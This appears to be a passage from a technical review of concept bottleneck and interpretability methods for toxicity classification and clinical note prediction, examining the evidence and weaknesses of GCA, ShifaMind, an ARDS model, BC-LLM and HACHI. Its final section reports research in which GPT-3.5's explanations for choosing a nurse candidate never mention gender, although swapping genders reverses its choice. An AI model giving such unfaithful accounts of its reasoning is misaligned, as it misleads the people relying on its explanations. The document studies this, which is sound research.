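Searching for missing concepts by hand is slow, and a person may never think of one the network needs. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) train a network to learn a set of numerical dimensions while it learns to predict the labels. Language models name the dimensions afterwards, which reverses the usual order and means nobody has to write a list of concepts. The main experiments use online comments labelled for toxicity, Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, and AG News.

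### From the layers to the label

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes a text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the last layer's numbers. Gated Concept Adapters (GCA) attach a small readout to several layers, or to all of them in the toxicity model. The readout turns a token's list h into a shorter list of concept values c:

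z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

r = W₂z + b₂

g = sigmoid((W₃r + b₃) / τ)

c = g ⊙ r

The W's and b's are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much shorter than h, which makes it harder for the readout to copy h. The gate g works like the one in the adjective model but acts on each token separately, so it can suppress a dimension for one token and let it through for the next. The constant τ sets how sharply the gate switches. The program then pools the tokens by taking a weighted average of each dimension over the text. The toxicity model has 40 dimensions at each of the 22 layers of ModernBERT-base, a small text classifier, giving 880 pooled values per comment.

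The label predictor receives only these pooled values. For each label, it gives every layer a weight a and every dimension a weight w:

logit = Σ (a × c × w) + b, summed over all layers and dimensions

A dimension's support for the label is the product of the layer weight, the dimension's value and the dimension weight. For example, a layer weight of 0.5, a value of −0.8 and a dimension weight of −3 give a support of 1.2. Values can be negative, so a dimension has two poles, and either can count as evidence of toxicity.

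The layer weights vary from text to text, as the weights in LICEM do. But GCA computes them from the pooled values alone, so the text affects the label only through these 880 values, and two comments with the same values always get the same label.

The readouts don't restrict what the layers underneath compute, because each layer still passes its full output, unchanged, to the next. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim an auditable path to the prediction, not a complete account of the network. The later layers may already encode that a comment is toxic, and a dimension may simply reflect that result.

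On toxicity, the bottleneck lowers F1 only slightly, from 0.716 for ModernBERT without it to 0.708 for GCA, on about 180,000 test comments. On emotions, the average F1 over the 28 labels falls from 0.523 to 0.459, with the largest losses on rare emotions. Adding the readouts to a network already trained on the task and then frozen recovers most of this loss, bringing the average F1 to 0.509.

### Dimensions without a definition

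Besides minimizing the prediction error, training penalizes large values, gates that stay open for every token, and dimensions that rise and fall together. It also penalizes the entropy of the dimensions' shares of the total activity in a text, which is low when a few dimensions account for most of that activity. The toxicity model's entropy averages 1.64, close to the 1.61 that five equally active dimensions would have. Ten dimensions account for 96% of its activity.

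These penalties make the dimensions few and distinct, but don't require any of them to correspond to something a person would recognise. This is the main difference from a system such as xList-Hate, where "threat" has a meaning before the model processes any comments, so people can mark the threats in a sample and count the model's mistakes. A GCA dimension has no correct value to compare with, so researchers can't measure its concept accuracy or leakage until somebody has decided what it stands for. A moderator can't correct it either. She can set it to 0, but if the dimension has two poles, 0 is a point between them and doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is absent.

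### How the dimensions get their names

To name each dimension, the program collects the short phrases and example texts that activate the dimension most, along with phrases from the opposite pole. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each generate a candidate name, and Qwen2 7B selects one of the two. Training and prediction do not use the names.

Ranjbar and colleagues then had an automated auditor check 100 names for each data set in three rounds. The auditor rated from 1 to 5 how well the phrases and examples supported the name, how coherent they were and how specific the name was. A name passed if it scored at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity in two of the three rounds. On toxicity 62% passed, compared with 65% on emotions and 68% on AG News. Agreement between rounds was also lower on toxicity, with a kappa of 0.47.

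Some of the failures would badly mislead a moderator. One pole of a dimension was named "anti-Muslim sentiment", although its main evidence was crude sexual language and the identity-related phrases came mostly from the opposite pole. Another dimension was named "negative moral character / thank", but several of its main examples were people saying thank you. On AG News, a dimension named "politics" was active on text about sports injuries and football clubs.

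The 62% is also a generous estimate, because the auditor saw the same kind of evidence as the models that chose the names. It checked whether a name summarised that evidence, but not whether the dimension was active on other texts that fit the name. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", in a data set where "Tom" never appears anywhere else. The feature will probably be named "Tom", and the name will get a perfect score when validated on the same data. In an informal check of that paper's own features, about half had descriptions that were at least slightly too broad.

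A dimension's name can also depend on the collection of texts used to choose it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit whose most activating sentences all seemed to be about song titles in one data set but had nothing to do with songs in Wikipedia. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early test of names GPT-4 wrote for single neurons of GPT-2 XL, found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. GCA's names may be better, because BERT and GPT-2 XL are old and GCA trains its dimensions to be more selective than ordinary neurons, but the audit can't show that they are.

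*Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests descriptions in three stronger ways. It generates new texts from a description and checks whether they activate the feature, asks whether the description fits texts that are known to activate the feature, and changes the feature to see whether the model's writing changes accordingly. The first test would be easy to apply to GCA. One of GCA's false alarms is "What a load of rubbish!", which it scores 0.93 for toxicity. If a dimension named "insulting or derogatory comments" is active on many new sentences that, like this one, dismiss a claim without insulting anyone, its name is wrong.

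Sometimes no name fits a learned concept. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that matching learned concepts to real ones afterwards works only if the model distinguishes between the real ones. Relabelling can fix a network that labels every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4, but it can't separate two digits that the network gives the same code. Similarly, a dimension that responds equally to slurs and to neutral mentions of a group needs retraining, whatever it is named.

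*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which is about images, treats a feature's name as a hypothesis. The system names the features of a trained network, labels a sample of images for the presence of each named concept, and trains a new concept layer on those labels. Half of the sampled images in which the feature is inactive closely resemble images in which it is active, which helps expose names that are too broad. Applying this method to toxicity would give each concept a meaning that people could check, but it would require the annotation that GCA was designed to avoid.

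### Removing the dimensions that matter most

Ranjbar and colleagues test the dimensions by ablation. For each comment that the model correctly calls toxic, they rank the dimensions by how strongly they support that label, set the highest-ranked ones to zero and recompute the prediction. The predicted probability falls by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when they zero the same number of dimensions at random. They zeroed the top ten in the emotion experiment and presumably did the same for toxicity.

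The comparison shows that the label predictor relies on the dimensions the ranking picks out, but it can't show what those dimensions mean. Swapping the names "insulting language" and "thanks" would leave both figures unchanged, because the calculation doesn't use the names.

A large drop is also close to guaranteed, because the dimensions are ranked by their contribution to the logit. If the layer weights stayed fixed, removing contributions that add up to 2 would lower the logit by 2, taking a probability of 0.88 down to 0.5. The program recalculates the layer weights, so the real drop may differ. Random removal is a weak baseline because only about 22 of the 880 dimensions are noticeably active on average, so ten random choices have a 78% chance of missing all of them. Removing ten random *active* dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

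The controls on the emotion data confirm that the drop is weak evidence about concepts. In the table, the gap is the drop after targeted removal minus the drop after random removal, and the concept objective is the set of extra penalties.

| Readouts | Concept objective | Average F1 | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | Yes | 0.459 | 0.282 |
| All 12 layers | No | 0.451 | 0.368 |
| Last layer only | Yes | 0.459 | 0.395 |
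| Last layer only | No | 0.463 | 0.479 |

The last control has one layer of readouts and was not trained towards any concepts, yet its gap is the largest of the four. Ranjbar and colleagues explain that removing dimensions is naturally disruptive when all the evidence passes through one small layer. If that layer has 56 dimensions, like each layer of the full model, removing ten takes out 18% of them, compared with 1.5% of the full model's 672.

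By design, all four models predict the label from the dimensions alone, so the gap mostly reflects how concentrated the evidence is in a few dimensions rather than how much the label predictor relies on them overall. This also explains why the concept objective lowers the gap on emotions but raises it on AG News, from 0.049 to 0.395. Without the objective, the AG News dimensions are highly correlated, so the remaining ones can make up for the ten that were removed.

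To test whether the dimensions mean what their names suggest, one could select dimensions by name and remove them. For example, one could switch off every dimension named for insults and check whether toxicity predictions fall for insulting comments but not for threats that contain no insult. Sun and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with "overpriced".

### What concept purity measures

Ranjbar and colleagues compared GCA with two other concept methods, CB-LLM and HI-Concept, on AG News. HI-Concept, from *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023), looks for concepts with a large effect on a classifier's predictions. "Redundancy" is the average strength of the correlation between concepts.

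| Model | Accuracy | Redundancy | Purity | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA | 0.944 | 0.204 | 0.510 | 0.395 |
| GCA on a frozen, already trained classifier | 0.951 | 0.178 | 0.385 | 0.426 |
| Same readouts as GCA, no concept objective | 0.941 | 0.453 | 0.470 | 0.049 |
| CB-LLM | 0.945 | 0.275 | 0.820 | 0.309 |
| HI-Concept | 0.947 | 0.671 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

The models are about equally accurate, but CB-LLM has by far the highest purity. The paper doesn't define the term, which normally describes how well a grouping of documents matches known classes. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives the standard formula:

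purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

Here N is the number of documents, ωₖ is a group and cⱼ is a class. Purity is the number of documents in each group's most common class, summed over all groups and divided by N. The natural way to apply this to concepts is to group texts by their most active concept. Suppose "currency" is the most active concept in 40 news stories, half of them business and half world news, and "team names" is the most active in 60, all of them sport. Purity is (20 + 60) / 100, or 0.8.

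"Currency" is a clear concept, but it lowers the score in this example because currencies matter in both kinds of news. A concept that was active on every business story, whatever its name, would raise the score. High purity therefore means that concepts line up with labels. Four concepts called "world", "sport", "business" and "technology" would explain nothing, yet they would give a perfect classifier the highest purity.

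Purity also tends to rise with the number of groups, and reaches 1 when each document has its own group. But the number of groups can't explain CB-LLM's lead, since CB-LLM has 216 concepts on AG News and GCA has 672 dimensions. CB-LLM's training is a better explanation. Its "correction" sets a concept's target to zero for every text outside the class the concept came from, so the most active concept will usually come from the list for the right class. CB-LLM's accuracy in the comparison matches what Sun and colleagues report with the correction, so Ranjbar and colleagues almost certainly used the corrected version. Measuring purity without the correction would show how much of CB-LLM's 0.82 purity comes from the labels in the targets.

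Low purity isn't evidence of clear concepts either. The version of GCA with the highest accuracy has the lowest purity. This is possible because concepts can identify a class in combination. If one concept occurs in all world and business stories and another in all business and technology stories, the two together separate the four classes perfectly, though each is split evenly between two of them. The purity of 0.385 could come from sensible concepts shared between classes or from meaningless mixtures. To tell which, people would have to mark where each named concept occurs within a single class, such as which world news stories mention currencies.

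### Reducing sensitivity to identity words

Toxicity classifiers tend to treat the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as signs of toxicity, and GCA's dimensions can learn the same association. Ranjbar and colleagues tried to weaken it by freezing the trained model and learning one multiplier for each dimension and label, plus a small adjustment to each label's bias. They trained the multipliers to preserve the original toxicity predictions, reduce false alarms on comments that mention identity groups, and keep the logit stable when one identity word replaces another.

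*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced three of the measures and the comment data. Each of the three is an AUC for ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one, but they differ in which toxic and harmless comments they compare.

| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual shift | Average change in the toxicity logit, in either direction, when an identity word is swapped | 0.448 | 0.236 |
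| BPSN AUC | Toxic comment from outside the group's comments against a harmless one that mentions the group | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | Toxic comment that mentions the group against a harmless one from outside | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Subgroup AUC | Both comments mention the group | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| F1 | Balance between false alarms and missed toxic comments | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between the predicted probability and the share of comments that are toxic | 0.279 | 0.315 |
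| Brier score | Average squared difference between the probability and the true answer (0 or 1) | 0.152 | 0.150 |

The counterfactual shift fell substantially, from 0.448 to 0.236. For a comment with a toxicity probability of 0.50, the first shift could raise the probability to 0.61 and the second to 0.56. Shrinking every logit by the same factor would also reduce this measure without making the model fairer, but it would leave the AUCs unchanged. The BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC rose, so the multipliers did more than shrink the logits. Harmless comments that mention a group now score higher than toxic comments that don't mention it 6.6% of the time, down from 9.5%.

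The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive), however, got worse. Toxic comments that mention a group now score below harmless comments that don't mention it 4.9% of the time, up from 3.0%. A site using this model would be more likely to miss attacks on the groups it was trying to treat fairly.

The three AUCs suggest that the multipliers mainly lowered the scores of comments that mention identity groups, both toxic and harmless. Suppose a neutral remark about a religion scores 0.70 and an attack on its followers scores 0.80. Among comments that don't mention the religion, an insult scores 0.65 and a harmless outburst scores 0.75. If the first two scores fall by 0.10, the neutral remark correctly ranks below the insult, but the attack now wrongly ranks below the outburst. The attack and the neutral remark are still 0.10 apart. This fits the almost unchanged subgroup AUC, which measures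 only how well the model separates attacks from harmless mentions of the same group.

Borkan and colleagues recommend looking at the measures for a range of groups, but the GCA results give only one figure for each measure. An average could hide a large improvement for one religion and a worse result for another.

Calibration was poor even before the multipliers were added. An error of 0.279 means, for example, that 32% of the comments given a 0.60 probability of being toxic might really be toxic. Training gives toxic comments extra weight, which tends to inflate the model's probabilities. The multipliers increased the calibration error and improved the Brier score by less than the variation between training runs. Moderators shouldn't read the model's scores, or the 0.347 drop in the ablation test, as real-world probabilities.

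The experiment didn't use the concept names. The training procedure found the multipliers without anyone choosing a named dimension, such as "anti-Muslim sentiment", to turn down. It also couldn't have turned down a single named dimension, because the multipliers act after the model has combined the layers. Each multiplier scales the same-numbered dimension of every layer, so the first dimension of layer 3 and the first dimension of layer 20 share a multiplier, even though they have separate names and may respond to different things.

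GCA is still easier to adjust than a network that needs full retraining, and 280 multipliers are few enough to publish. But developers could scale the final list of features in an ordinary classifier in the same way, and Ranjbar and colleagues don't report how GCA compares with that. If applying 280 multipliers to ModernBERT's own features reduced the counterfactual shift as much, with the same loss of F1, the concept layer would not be the reason for the improvement.

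## Clinical notes: diagnosis codes and risk prediction through concepts

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and a coder uses it to assign codes from ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses that hospitals use for billing and statistics. If a system proposed a kidney code and displayed "dialysis" and "creatinine" as its concepts, the coder could look for both in the summary. Other clinical systems use notes to estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient will return within weeks. Both tasks require handling long texts, and the writer of the note may already have known the diagnosis or the risk.

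### ShifaMind: a gate in place of a list of scores

In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) assign 50 common ICD-10 codes to discharge summaries from 113,918 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. They argue that reducing a long note to a short list of scores loses too much information, so they multiply two long lists of numbers instead.

The 160 concepts include "fever", "insulin", "gout" and "chest". A program, rather than human annotators, labels the notes by searching for each concept's name. It marks the concept as present if the name occurs at least once without a nearby negation, such as "denies" or "no evidence of". On a sample of 5,000 notes, the negation rule removed 10.8% of the matches that a plain keyword search found. The labels show that a word occurs, which doesn't always mean that the patient has the condition. For example, the program would probably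 mark "stroke" as present in a note that mentions a stroke the patient's mother had. Because "chest" is not a condition, it is unclear what marking it as absent would mean about the patient.

A clinical version of ModernBERT first turns the note into one vector per token and a vector p_t that summarises the whole note. Each concept then has a learned query, which takes a weighted average of the token vectors. The average of the 160 results is the "concept-grounded" vector p_c. Like p_t, it has 768 numbers. The codes come from these formulas:

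gate: g = sigmoid(W₂ ReLU(W₁[p_t ; p_c] + b₁) + b₂)

gated vector: z = LayerNorm(g ⊙ p_c)

logits for the 50 codes: W_d z + b_d

[p_t ; p_c] denotes the vectors p_t and p_c joined end to end. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a list of numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned adjustment.

The concept scores that the coder sees come from a separate layer, ĉ = sigmoid(W_c p_t + b_c), and the formulas for the codes don't use them. Setting "insulin" to 0 therefore changes no codes, which is the extreme case of a bypass. Sved and Lu acknowledge that the diagnosis path doesn't use these scores but still present the system as a concept bottleneck with scores for inspection.

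### Whether the gate is a bypass

p_t can affect the logits only by multiplying p_c, so if p_c were all zeros, the logits would be the same for every note. They claim that the diagnosis therefore still depends only on concepts. But p_c won't be all zeros for a real note, and multiplying by p_t can carry as much information as adding it.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 768, and p_c is (1, 1) for two different notes. Their p_t vectors differ, so the gate is (0.9, 0.1) for the first note and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. LayerNorm turns the products of p_c and the gate into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a code's weights are 3 and −3, its logits are 6 and −6, which give the code a probability above 0.99 for the first note and below 0.01 for the second. This difference comes entirely from the gate, since both notes have the same p_c. Gate values of 0.51 and 0.49 would have almost the same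 effect, because LayerNorm enlarges small differences.

The concept vector may not represent the named concepts either. Each query starts out with the name of a concept, but no part of the training loss rewards the "fever" query for finding fever. The keyword labels train the separate layer and the text encoder underneath it. Another part of the loss pulls p_c towards p_t, the summary of the whole note. Sved and Lu concede that they have not validated whether the queries detect the named concepts.

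The ablations don't rule out a bypass:

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| ShifaMind | 0.712 |
| ShifaMind without the loss that pulls p_c towards p_t | 0.715 |
| ShifaMind with p_t in place of p_c | 0.689 |
| Ordinary bottleneck with 160 concept scores | 0.164 |
| LAAT, the best conventional system tested | 0.711 |

ShifaMind's accuracy is competitive, since it ties with LAAT. But the version that replaces p_c with p_t has no concept queries in its diagnosis path, and it still keeps 97% of the F1 and scores slightly higher than four of the five conventional systems in the comparison. The queries add 0.023 to F1, though 160 randomly initialized queries might add as much. None of the ablations removes p_t from the gate, which could be done by computing the gate from p_c alone. Without retraining, researchers could also give the gate the p_t of another patient's note and count how many codes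 change.

Poor training is a more likely cause of the 0.164 than the width of the layer, so the result is weak evidence for the claim that a narrow layer of scores can't support the task. The layer has 160 scores, and 50 logits need at most 50 numbers. The concept list also contains close matches for several codes. For example, a rule that assigned the gout code whenever "gout" appeared without a negation would probably do fairly well on that code. Fitting a simple classifier to the keyword labels would show how much accuracy they support.

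### Measures that mostly restate accuracy

Sved and Lu also report three measures of interpretability. The first is the share of true diagnoses for which the system predicts the diagnosis and correctly detects at least one of the five concepts most correlated with it. ShifaMind scores 0.704 and the ordinary bottleneck 0.147. But this share can't exceed recall, the share of true diagnoses that the system predicts, which is 0.761 for ShifaMind and 0.162 for the bottleneck. Dividing the first measure by recall shows that both systems detect such a concept for over 90% of the diagnoses they correctly predict, so the difference in their scores comes from accuracy. The second measure is recall on notes that contain a relevant concept, so it also reflects accuracy.

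The third measures how strongly the logits respond to small changes in p_c, and gives 1.314. An appendix reports the same value for their response to p_t through the gate. If both figures are right, the summary of the whole note influences the codes as much as the concept vector does. But an exact match is suspicious, and one figure may be a copying error.

In the last test, they hid the names of the five concepts most correlated with a diagnosis and ran the system again on the altered text. The probability of the diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. This is good evidence that the codes depend on medically related words. The test can't show whether the information from those words reaches the prediction through p_t or p_c, because hiding a word changes both, and LAAT might well pass the same test. The five concepts are also not always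 the most obvious reasons for a diagnosis. For high blood fats, they are "aspirin", "hypertension", "coronary", "cabg" (a heart bypass operation) and "diabetes", although the full list includes "cholesterol" and "lipid".

### Respiratory distress: concepts from a note written afterwards

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often don't record as ARDS. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) try to find past cases in MIMIC-IV so that researchers can study them. A clinician reviewed the records of 1,953 patients and judged that 1,030 had ARDS.

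The basic model uses measurements such as blood pressure and urine output to predict 14 concepts, mostly failure scores for particular organs, and then predicts the label from those concepts. The extended model also uses eight yes-or-no answers from Llama 3, which reads discharge summaries, x-ray reports and heart scans. The questions cover pneumonia, aspiration (inhaling food or fluid), pancreatitis, cardiac arrest, heart failure, lung injury from a transfusion, shadows on both lungs, and an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS.

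The answers raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79 and recall from 0.69 to 0.89. An ordinary neural network's accuracy also rose from 0.69 to 0.79 when it received the same answers. The gain therefore comes from the notes, not the bottleneck, although the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

Many of the "yes" answers are wrong. The program splits long documents into chunks and records "yes" if Llama answers yes for any of them. If Llama wrongly answered yes for 3% of chunks, a document with ten chunks would have a 26% chance of a false "yes". When experts checked three concepts, the program had found over 90% of the true cases of each, but only 56% of its "yes" answers were correct for pneumonia, 53% for heart failure and 24% for pancreatitis. If a doctor saw "pancreatitis" among the reasons for a prediction, it would probably be false.

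### Why this need not reduce leakage

Narain and colleagues argue that the new concepts reduce leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labelling, but the clinician who assigned the labels also read the free-text notes. Doctors write discharge summaries at the end of the stay, when the diagnosis is usually known, and the researchers chose these summaries partly because they include final diagnoses. If a summary includes a diagnosis of ARDS, the clinician and Llama may both be relying on the same sentence. Answering the question about the overall impression of ARDS amounts to giving the label itself, much like rating "overall restaurant quality" in the Text Bottleneck Model.

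Using a recorded diagnosis is legitimate for finding past cases. But it changes what the explanation means, since "overall impression of ARDS" may mean only that a doctor had already made the diagnosis. The model also can't be expected to be as accurate for a patient who is still in intensive care and has no discharge summary. The researchers list training on time-limited data as future work.

The ARDS question doesn't account for the whole gain. With "pneumonia" as the only added concept, accuracy was 0.76, and with the impression of ARDS alone it was 0.73. But pneumonia is also a diagnosis that a summary can state outright. A fairer test would leave out the ARDS question, delete stated diagnoses from the notes and measure accuracy again. The basic model may need a similar check, because its "pre-existing" conditions include ICD-10 codes J80 to J99, and J80 is the code for ARDS. If the program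 took codes from the same admission, some patients' inputs contained the answer.

The main evidence for lower leakage is that the mutual information between predicted and true labels rose from 0.08 to 0.21. But this measures how accurate the predictions are, not whether the model reached them by good reasoning or by copying the diagnosis. With two equally common classes and errors spread evenly between them, 69% accuracy corresponds to about 0.11 bits and 79% to about 0.26.

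The researchers measure leakage in an appendix, but only in the 14 original concepts. They leave out the eight answers from the notes, where a written diagnosis would enter. On average, the extra information each score carried about the label rose from 0.012 to 0.020, which they consider immaterial, while the extra information the scores carried about one another fell from 0.015 to 0.010.

The interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers changed concept values only for patients whom the model had misclassified, so the changes could not make a correct prediction wrong. In the basic model, using the true values corrected 24 of 77 missed cases and 40 of 46 false alarms. Using the average over the training patients instead corrected 26 and 40. Since the average corrected at least as many errors as the true values, a corrected prediction doesn't show that the original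 concept score was wrong. In one case study, the researchers corrected a false alarm by switching off the concept for ARDS, which comes close to telling the model the answer.

### Searching through many possible lists of questions

ShifaMind and the ARDS model both start from a list of concepts that somebody wrote. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) instead have a language model propose questions and use the data to choose among them. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of questions such as "Does the note mention the patient having a history of drug use?" The language model answers these questions for every note, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the answers alone.

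The program repeatedly tries to replace one question. It drops a question and shows the language model the phrases that best predict the outcome in a random half of the data, beyond what the remaining questions already explain. The language model proposes new questions and answers them for every note. The program then uses the other half of the data to decide whether to accept a replacement. In the version with a single candidate, the probability of acceptance is

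α = min(1, P(held-back outcomes | new list) / P(held-back outcomes | old list))

The program always accepts a question into its list if the question makes the held-out outcomes more probable, and accepts it half the time if it makes them half as probable. Because slightly worse lists sometimes survive, the program produces a sample of plausible lists rather than a single best one, and averages their predictions.

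Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to help a hospital predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The hospital's existing model, which used laboratory results and other structured data, had an AUC of 0.60. With four questions about the notes, the AUC was 0.64, but the improvement is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.70. The model with these questions was trained on 1,000 patients and tested on another 500. Four clinicians rated the questions 2.5 out of 3 for relevance on average, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts from the other methods and the main features of the existing model.

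The sampled lists varied a lot. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of them, "complex medical history" in 59%, "hypertension" in 47%, "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%, and "outpatient follow-up appointments being scheduled" in 29%.

### What clinicians changed

Two years later, much of the same team involved clinicians in the search. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, in which an AI agent searches for questions in a similar way but keeps only the best list. A team of clinicians and data scientists reviews that list, changes the instructions or the data, and runs the search again. Each review took one to two hours.

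The first project was to identify which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury. It used emergency department notes from two hospital sites, and the data set began with 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who didn't. The numbers in brackets are the questions' weights.

| Round | AUC | Questions about | What the team changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), whether the note gives a coma score (1.23), no seizures (1.10) | Removed children with an earlier diagnosis or scan result, and required questions about the patient |
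| 2 | 0.90 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal coma score and aged two or over (1.50), convulsions (1.04), altered mental state (0.82), intact cranial nerves (−0.65) | Required the direction of each weight to match what the language model expected |
| 3 | 0.90 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), earlier mild brain injury (1.41), swelling at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) | Gave the two sites equal weight in training |
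| 4 | 0.91 | Loss of consciousness (1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), injury to the head (0.08), walking normally (−0.22) | – |

The AUC hardly changed between rounds and was highest in the first, but the reviews were useful because they revealed that this highest figure was inflated. "Brain bleed" made the clinicians suspicious because doctors normally learn of a bleed from a scan. They found that many children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed, and removed them, which left 304 cases. Such earlier diagnoses are the kind of information that was deliberately added to the ARDS model. The readable list of questions made the problem visible, but only to someone who knew when doctors learn of a bleed.

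The third review also found a gap between the two sites that the overall AUC had hidden. The AUC was 0.93 at one site and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied about a quarter of the patients. Equal weighting raised the second figure to 0.80 and left the first unchanged.

The rule about directions is more debatable. In round 2, a normal coma score counted as evidence of brain injury, which makes no medical sense. Forbidding such weights makes the explanation more plausible, but it may also hide a useful warning about the data. For example, doctors may record a normal score mainly for children they are worried about, and the data would still reflect that habit under the rule.

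The second project predicted kidney injury after surgery, using notes on 1,600 patients, half of whom developed it. The first list of ten questions had an AUC of 0.60. The team noticed that the prompts covered only the patient and not the operation, and the anaesthetist suggested further risk factors, such as how long the surgery would take. After the team changed the prompts accordingly, the AUC rose to 0.70. The team then asked for precise definitions, such as "heart rate > 100 bpm" for a fast heartbeat, and the AUC rose to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three AUCs were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the definitions probably made the questions clearer without improving the predictions.

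HACHI also beat simpler methods that used unrevised lists of risk factors, which gave AUCs of 0.88 for brain injury and 0.70 for kidney injury. A medical AI system proposed the kidney list. The brain injury list combined that system's suggestions with features originally considered by the developers of PECARN, a widely used rule for deciding which children need a head scan. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians could answer the final questions themselves, without a language model. The concept predictor would then be a person who can explain each answer, which no other system here offers. But the reported accuracy comes from the language model's answers, and the published prompt asked for probabilities from 0 to 1, so someone would have to measure accuracy again with clinicians answering yes or no.

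### What one list explains when several would do

The lists from rounds 2 and 3 have the same AUC but share only one of their five questions. AUC is a coarse measure, and at a similar rate of detected injuries, the round 2 list cleared 61.5% of the uninjured children and the round 3 list cleared 74.9%. But the uncertainty intervals for these figures overlap widely, so the data don't clearly favour either list.

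The choice can matter a lot for an individual child. Suppose two boys have the same answers to every question, except that one has swelling at the back of his head and vision changes. In the round 3 model, these two signs add 1.21 + 1.07 = 2.28 to his logit, which multiplies his estimated odds of a brain injury by almost ten. The round 2 model has no question about either sign, so it gives both boys the same estimate. The last step of each model is exact, but a doctor using only one of them wouldn't learn that the two models treat these signs differently.

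More data will not always settle which version of a concept to use. Feng and colleagues note that a concept such as smoking has endless versions. In a test with simulated outcomes, where they knew the true questions, BC-LLM kept several versions of the smoking question that were "essentially impossible to distinguish". They counted a question as correct if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 with the answers to a true question. If half the patients get a "yes" to each question, a correlation of 0.5 means the answers agree for only 75% of patients. "Smokes now" can predict about as well as "has ever smoked", but a patient who quit ten years ago would get opposite answers.

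"Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors" states that BC-LLM converges to the correct concepts as the data grow, but it proves that the probability concentrates on the set of concept lists that predict best. The method therefore finds the best list if there is only one. If several lists tie, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will single one out, and no method could do so from predictive accuracy alone.

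The chosen list therefore explains how one model reached its prediction, not why the outcome occurs, and a concept missing from the list may still be relevant. This limit is separate from leakage or a bypass, and would remain even if every answer were correct and the model reached each one for the right reason. It also applies to the experts' and GPT-4o's lists of adjectives for offensive posts.

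The limit matters most when people act on a concept. Clinicians thought some of BC-LLM's questions suggested actions the hospital could take, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments. Patients with appointments may be readmitted less often because the appointments help, or because healthier and better-supported patients are easier to schedule. Having an appointment would predict readmission in both cases, but scheduling more appointments would help only in the first.

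BC-LLM keeps many lists of concepts, which at least shows how much depends on the choice of list. There is stronger evidence that a concept matters if it appears in most of the lists than if it appears in a few. But this evidence can mislead when all the lists come from the same data. Loss of consciousness was on HACHI's list in every round, yet the team found that it did little to identify injured children at the smaller site.

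However, averaged predictions no longer have one short explanation. If 20 lists of four questions contribute to a patient's estimate, a doctor can't read it as a single weighted sum. A hospital could instead show one list and report how many of the 20 would flag the patient. If 19 would, the decision doesn't depend much on which questions the program happened to keep. If only 11 would, the choice of questions matters much more, and the doctor should treat the displayed reasons with more caution.

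## Comparing stated concepts with a model's internal states

A doctor can read all five questions on one of HACHI's lists and still not know why the language model answered yes to "altered mental state". Llama's adjective scores and Mistral's answers about a hateful comment are also unexplained. Researchers study how models reach such answers by changing a concept in the text and checking how the answer changes, or by looking for the concept in the network's activations. Most of their experiments use either ordinary classifiers or language models that explain their own answers, but the same methods could test the concept predictor in a bottleneck.

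### Changing one concept in the question

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62% of the time, but never gender.

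The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose A, the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. One explanation for choosing B had cited her problem-solving skills, while one for choosing A cited the experience that comes with age. Either would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the question.

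Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure. The causal effect of a concept is the average, over its alternative values, of

D_KL( P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

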